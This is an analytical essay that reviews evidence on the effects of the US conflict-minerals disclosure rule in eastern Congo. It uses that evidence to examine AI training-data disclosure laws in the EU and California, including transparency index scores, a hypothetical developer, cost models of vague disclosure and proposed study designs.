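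The most disturbing result is an estimated rise in infant deaths. In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) studied children born before 2013 and described the law as a de facto boycott. They estimated that it raised the probability of infant death in villages near targeted mines by at least 143%, to about two and a half times what it would have been without the policy. They also found suggestive evidence that mothers were using less health care for their babies, which fits a loss of income.

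All of these comparisons could underestimate how much the law increased violence, because armed groups may have left targeted territories to fight in the parts of eastern Congo used as the benchmark. Bloem (2023), in *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, avoided this problem by comparing the whole of the Congo with African countries that the rule did not cover. Before the law, the average Congolese district had a violent event in one month out of seven. Bloem found that the law roughly doubled this rate. When he ran the same test on other countries, he almost never found as large a change.

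Comparing whole countries creates a different problem, because it treats anything else that happened in the Congo after 2010 as an effect of the law, including the M23 rebellion, which began in 2012. When Bloem combined the Congo with the nine neighbouring countries that the rule covers, he found no effect on violence.

### Did violence fall later?

The main evidence in the rule's favour comes from Baik and colleagues, who argue that its benefits could appear only after companies began filing reports in 2014. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and compared mining areas with other areas, inside and outside the ten covered countries, from 2010 to 2019. After 2014, mining areas in the covered countries had about 35% fewer conflicts than the comparison would predict. Conflict there also became less sensitive to rises in mineral prices, as one would expect if armed groups were finding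 it harder to sell the minerals they controlled.

But Baik and colleagues caution that violence in those areas may have stayed level while it rose in mining areas elsewhere. Their data also covered large industrial mines and did not clearly separate conflict minerals from others. So they ran a second test on artisanal mines in eastern Congo and reported that violence fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common and rose where gold mines were common.

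That summary is more favourable than the underlying estimates. The monthly chance of a conflict rose by 10.7 percentage points in targeted territories relative to others, but each tin, tantalum or tungsten mine reduced that increase by 0.3 points, and each gold mine added 0.1. In a targeted territory with no gold and 27 mines of the other three metals, the average for territories that had any, the chance of conflict rose by 10.7 points and fell by about 8.2, a net increase of 2.5 points. The reported 22.8% reduction reflects only the 8.2-point fall and leaves out the 10.7-point rise. By these estimates, a targeted territory without gold would have needed about 36 tin, tantalum or tungsten mines before its chance of conflict fell.

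Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, also object to the starting date of Baik and colleagues' data. The data begin in 2010, so nearly all of the "before" period comes after Congress had passed the law and buyers had started to leave. Rockmore and colleagues, who work for the US government but wrote in their own names, used data from July 2004 to December 2022 and measured the law's effect from July 2010. They found no fall in violence. In targeted areas with an average number of gold mines, violent events became 69% more likely, while tin, tantalum and tungsten mines made no clear difference.

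They also checked whether better record-keeping had created the increase. A local monitoring project, the Kivu Security Tracker, was the only source for 6% of recorded violent events in 2017 and 38% in 2018. The result for gold mines was similar when they excluded the events that only the tracker had recorded.

Both groups could be partly right. If the boycott made violence worse from 2010 and audited trade slowly replaced some of the lost business, violence could have eased after 2014 from an unusually high level. That would be a partial recovery from harm the law had helped to cause. In 2024, GAO concluded that "peace and security have not improved with the SEC disclosure rule", as quoted in RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025). This is a weaker claim than saying the rule caused the violence, but the rule was meant to reduce violence.

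### Separating the rule from the Congo's own ban

In September 2010, two months after the US law passed, President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining in the provinces of North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. The ban lasted until March 2011. It covered 22 of the 27 territories that Stoop and colleagues count as targeted by the US law, so researchers can't learn much by comparing places that had only the ban with places that had only the boycott, and have to rely mainly on timing.

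| Study | Places studied | Years | How far it separates the rule from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | Territories in eastern Congo | 2004–2012 | Little, because the ban fills much of the short period after the law |
| Parker and colleagues | Villages near targeted mines | Births before 2013 | Little, for the same reason |
| Stoop and colleagues | Territories in eastern Congo | 2004–2015 | Partly, because nearly five years follow the ban |
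| Bloem | The Congo and other African countries | 2004–2016 | Partly, because nearly six years follow the ban |
| Baik and colleagues | Africa, then eastern Congo | 2010–2019 | The ban is over by 2014 but distorts the "before" period |
| Rockmore and colleagues | Eastern Congo | 2004–2022 | Partly, because more than eleven years follow the ban |

An early draft of the first study, Parker and Vadheim's *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2014), named both the ban and the US law as the policies it examined. The studies that cover longer periods are better evidence about the rule, but a six-month ban can have lasting effects. Stoop and colleagues cite research suggesting that the ban moved control of mines to officers loyal to Kabila and let industrial companies expel artisanal miners.

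The trade figures are harder to attribute to the ban, because the region's exports stayed low relative to other minerals for years after it ended in March 2011. Prices also fit a boycott better than a ban, since a ban that makes a mineral scarce should normally raise its price, while a boycott lowers it. Moreau-Kastler estimates that local prices fell by about 16%, and Stoop and colleagues note that Chinese buyers, whom the rule did not cover, kept buying at a very large discount.

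Responsibility for the ban is also disputed. Rockmore and colleagues treat it as a reaction to the US law, which would make the law partly to blame for the harm the ban caused. Others suspect that the government used the campaign against conflict minerals as an excuse to favour industrial mining. Either way, the estimates of violence and infant deaths in the first two years are best read as measuring the combined effect of the law, the boycott and the ban.

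### A possible counterpart in AI

An AI developer with a reporting duty might similarly drop the sources it would have to name, such as well-documented open datasets, and keep material whose origin nobody can see. This is a hypothesis, since none of the research on minerals concerns AI.

Heron, the invented language model, shows how this could work. Its developer uses a public code collection, which it has to name and link to. Suppose the collection's compilers recorded where every file came from and admitted that some licences were unclear. Any programmer could search it, find their own work and complain. Suppose also that a broker, in roughly the role a legal haven plays for tin, offers a similar collection that is not publicly known and has no record of its sources. If the developer switched, it would only have to describe the new dataset in general terms. Its summary would attract fewer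 complaints, and the developer would know less about its own data.

Several things would have to be true for this to happen:

1. **Naming a source is riskier than describing it vaguely.** The EU template creates this difference between public datasets and little-known private ones. It does not create it for licensed data, whose suppliers stay unnamed, so it gives a developer little reason to drop a small publisher that sells it a licence. California's law asks for the sources or owners of datasets, and could have that effect if the state insisted on names.
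2. **The developer can find a substitute.** Buyers could leave the Congo because other countries sell tin. Popular web text also reaches developers by many routes, but an archive in a rarely written language may have no replacement.
3. **Nobody penalises the vague answer.** If the AI Office asked more questions about a dataset of unknown origin than about a named one with some flaws, the incentive would run the other way.
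4. **Checking a small supplier costs nearly as much as checking a large one.** Suppose a legal review costs $5,000. A developer will pay that for a news archive worth $2 million but not for local history articles worth $3,000. Moreau-Kastler found that the rule's administrative costs rose with the number of smelters in a company's supply chain, which gives some support to the idea that shorter lists are cheaper.

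The harm would also be different, because miners lose wages when buyers abandon their mine, whereas the owner of a website crawled without permission might be glad to be left out. Disclosure would more likely hurt small publishers hoping to sell licences, people paid to write or label examples for small suppliers, and researchers who depend on open datasets. The people who compile those datasets might also decide that keeping careful records only invites trouble.

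A shorter list of named datasets would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, because developers also drop datasets that are of poor quality or have led to lawsuits. The evidence would be stronger if developers covered by a disclosure law replaced named datasets with private ones of unknown origin, while similar developers outside the law did not.

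## Whether AI developers have changed what they collect or reveal

No published study appears to show that a disclosure law has made an AI developer collect different data. There is better evidence that developers reveal more, since the largest ones now publish the summaries the EU requires, although important answers are missing. It is hard to say how much more open they have become, because the main long-running record of their openness ends just before the EU requirement began.

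### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. "Foundation model" means much the same as the EU's "general-purpose AI model". For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies. Seven sent reports on their main models, and the researchers compiled reports for six other companies from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

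Twenty of the questions concern training data. Twelve cover how the company acquired it, including its five largest sources of public, licensed and synthetic data, three cover how the company processed it, and five cover its properties, such as its size and mix of languages. On average, companies scored 31% on acquisition and 15% on properties, and eight of the 13 scored zero on properties. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

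The table shows eight companies that appeared in both of the last two editions.

| Company | Overall score, 2024 | Overall score, 2025 | Data acquisition, 2025 | Data properties, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 8% | 0% |
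| Meta | 60 | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% |

The average score for all companies was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Much of this rise and fall comes from changes in method. In 2025 the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, made many of the others stricter, and scored a different set of companies.

Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as the rest, partly because they use the reports to release new information. The researchers first asked for such reports in 2024, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions. The share of companies that agreed to take part fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral and Anthropic were among those that stopped writing their own reports, which may explain part of the fall in Mistral's score.

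Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for its 2025 model. Meta stopped disclosing the instructions it gives to people who create training data. Google said it withheld its data sources partly because attackers who knew them could plant harmful material in them.

None of this can show what effect the EU rule had, because the companies chose their models in May 2025, before the duty to publish summaries began that August. The 2025 scores are useful mainly as a baseline, because Wan and colleagues matched their data questions to the categories in the EU template and expected the law to raise scores in 2026. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December.

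OpenAI's disclosures support the expectation of some improvement. The company met only one of the 12 criteria on data acquisition in 2025, but its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra names a public dataset and three models that generated synthetic data. IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in 2025, yet the AI Accountability Lab lists four IBM models and two Writer models among those missing an EU summary. Unless the lab overlooked some documents, even companies that volunteer a lot of information can fail to publish it in the form the law requires.

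### When vagueness costs less than accuracy

Developers have a financial reason to be vague, because an honest summary might help people sue them. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) thinks copyright lawsuits have already encouraged secrecy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when this would be true. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary language model, has a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, so its maximum EU fine is 3% of that, or $300 million. If it publishes a vague summary, it expects a 10% chance of having to pay $1 billion to settle claims over its data. An accurate summary would give claimants better evidence and raise that chance to 25%, adding 15% of $1 billion, or $150 million, to the developer's expected legal costs.

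The vague summary costs the developer nothing extra unless the AI Office acts. Suppose it then imposes the maximum fine and orders an accurate summary. The developer would pay the $300 million fine and take on the extra $150 million in expected legal costs, for a total of $450 million.

| Chance that the AI Office acts | Expected extra cost of a vague summary | Expected extra cost of an accurate summary |
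|---|---|---|
| 10% | $45 million | $150 million |
| 33% | $150 million | $150 million |
| 60% | $270 million | $150 million |

A vague summary is cheaper for the developer if the chance of enforcement is below one in three. If the AI Office only imposed a fine and didn't order the developer to correct the summary, the developer could keep its secrets, and that threshold would rise to 50%. If the fine were also only $50 million, a vague summary would be cheaper even if enforcement were certain.

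More useful disclosures need stronger enforcement. The European Parliament has called for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). If such a list raised the chance of the $1 billion settlement to 60%, accurate disclosure would cost an extra $500 million and the break-even chance would be about 63%.

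The developer could also replace its riskiest data sources for its next model. Suppose this costs $60 million, and an accurate summary then adds only $30 million in expected legal costs. The total of $90 million is cheaper than publishing a vague summary once the chance of enforcement passes 20%. Below that, the cheapest choice is to keep the same data and describe it vaguely. A disclosure rule could therefore change what developers collect, but only if they think someone will enforce it. It would have less effect on legal claims over data they have already copied.

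Nobody outside the AI Office knows how likely enforcement is, but developers may not be able to wait for the risk to pass. Under draft EU rules, each of six steps in an investigation would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), which could cost a large developer far more than a fine.

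California's penalties are much weaker. Shen and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty at $2,500 per violation, so a developer would need 60,000 violations to match the $150 million cost of disclosing accurately. A court might reach that number if it counted each affected customer as a violation, but not if it counted each missing answer as one. Private claimants can't collect the penalty and must show that the missing disclosure lost them money, which is harder than showing that a developer copied their work.

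The calculation fits what the large developers have published so far. They tend to disclose details that create little legal risk, such as the name of a crawler, and avoid listing the websites they scraped. But the calculation leaves out customers, who can make openness profitable. The four companies in the 2025 index that sell mainly to other businesses scored around five times as high as the rest on questions about data, computing and other inputs. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has a reason to ask where the data came from. IBM appeals to this concern in its marketing, contrasting its models with others "trained on pirated data", though it may also have less to hide.

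### Lawsuits, blocked crawlers and new techniques

Developers have changed their data practices in several ways since 2023, but disclosure laws explain little of this.

Licensing deals began too early for these laws to have been the main cause. Google announced an expanded partnership with Reddit in 2024, before the EU template existed. The template also lets developers tick "yes" for licences without naming the licensors, so it creates little pressure to sign more. Lawsuits are a more plausible cause, because a licence settles whether the developer had permission. Website blocking probably contributed too, since a publisher that blocks crawlers can sell access to its content.

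Disclosure may have more effect on whether developers respect opt-outs. A website owner who knows a crawler's name can block it and then check the server logs to see whether it stayed away. But OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and instructions for blocking it in August 2023, two years before the EU duty began. The AI Act separately requires developers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. If crawlers obeyed opt-outs more often after August 2025, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the summaries, the opt-out requirement or the fear of lawsuits.

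Compulsory summaries also played no part in the best-known withdrawals of data, those of LAION-5B, Books3 and Anthropic's pirated books.

Developers also use more synthetic data than before. Wan and colleagues link this to better models and more sophisticated ways of generating data, at a time when developers are running short of new public text. Legal risk may be another reason. The EU template gives developers little reason to switch to synthetic data, because they must describe the models that generated it.

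The most direct evidence of a response to the AI Act comes from Hugging Face. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications, along with users' discussions and notes on changes. Of the descriptions, 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Most of those contained a short statement that the developer complied or that users were responsible for complying, with little detail on how.

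The owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said in one discussion that they had retired the models to tidy up their range and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026". This is a response to the law, but it is weak evidence that disclosure changes conduct. The Act was only one of their two reasons, and it contains many requirements besides the training-data summary. Retiring an old model also does not show that a new one uses different data.

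According to another page, "an undocumented corpus is unusable without an audit" under the Act and most companies' purchasing policies. If many developers came to agree, they would have a reason to avoid poorly documented datasets, contrary to the fear that they will abandon well-documented datasets for obscure ones. One page is very little evidence, however, and the search would have missed any developer that changed its data without mentioning the Act.

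### If every developer uses the same data

Open Future suspects that the large developers all train on essentially the same public material. If so, even accurate summaries might not help customers choose between models.

If AI developers train on largely the same domains, customers who object to one developer's data can't avoid it by switching to another. Suppose Heron and its main rival each list 200,000 domains, and 190,000 appear on both lists. A customer who objects to unlicensed news articles would probably find that both models were trained on them. Nobody can test whether the lists overlap this way until at least two developers publish theirs.

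Some alternatives exist, such as Bria's model trained on licensed data, but they may not be good enough for a customer who needs one of the most capable models. Shen and colleagues suggest that any model may need copyrighted text to write news well.

Developers can also use the same websites in different ways. Orr notes that outsiders don't know how companies' crawlers decide which pages to collect first, and cites research suggesting that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources. The summaries don't show how much data came from each source, so two developers with identical lists could produce models that differ in ways customers care about.

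Identical lists could still influence lawmakers. Open Future argues that if every major model depends on the same public material, governments should spend less effort policing each act of copying and more effort sharing the profits with the people who created the material. Disclosure would then work through legislation, even if customers had no alternative to choose.

### How to measure the effect

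The EU set a later deadline for models released before 2 August 2025, so researchers could run a rough test by comparing models released in the year before that date with those released in the year after.

Researchers could measure what developers reveal by applying the scoring questions designed by Blankvoort and colleagues to all public documents about each model, whether or not it has a formal summary. Measuring what developers collect is harder, because most older models have no summary to compare with. Researchers would need an outside source, as Rauter did for oil companies' earlier payments. They could use website logs to check whether each company's crawlers became more likely to obey opt-outs after the rule took effect.

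Several things could bias the comparison:

- **Other events.** All the models that need a summary now are newer than the exempt ones. Anthropic's settlement came a month after the cut-off and California's law took effect four months after that, so either could look like an effect of the EU rule.
- **Slow effects.** The Commission published its template nine days before the cut-off and could not impose fines for another year. Developers had already collected the data for models they released that August. A study of those models would probably find too small an effect.
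- **Choice of date.** Developers with the most to hide had the most reason to release a model before the cut-off, or to present a later one as an update. The newer group would then look more open than the rule had made it.
- **Spillovers.** The same companies make both groups of models. If a company improved its records for new models and then updated its documents for old ones, the difference between them would shrink.
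- **Missing summaries.** A study that scored only published summaries would leave out the developers that ignored the rule. It should give them low scores instead.

A comparison group outside the rule would help with the first problem. Rauter could compare companies that had to report with competitors that did not, but few large AI developers fall outside both the EU rule and California's law. Those that avoid both markets are likely to differ from covered developers in many other ways.

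The 10% rule for domains could provide a better test of whether being named helps a website owner. Heron's developer would have to list only the 200,000 largest domains it scraped. Researchers could take the 5,000 sites on either side of that cutoff, which would be almost the same size, and compare how many received a licence offer or made a complaint over the next two years. Any clear difference would probably be due to the list, unless the developer had chosen its measure of size to keep particular sites off it. The study can't start until a developer publishes its domains.
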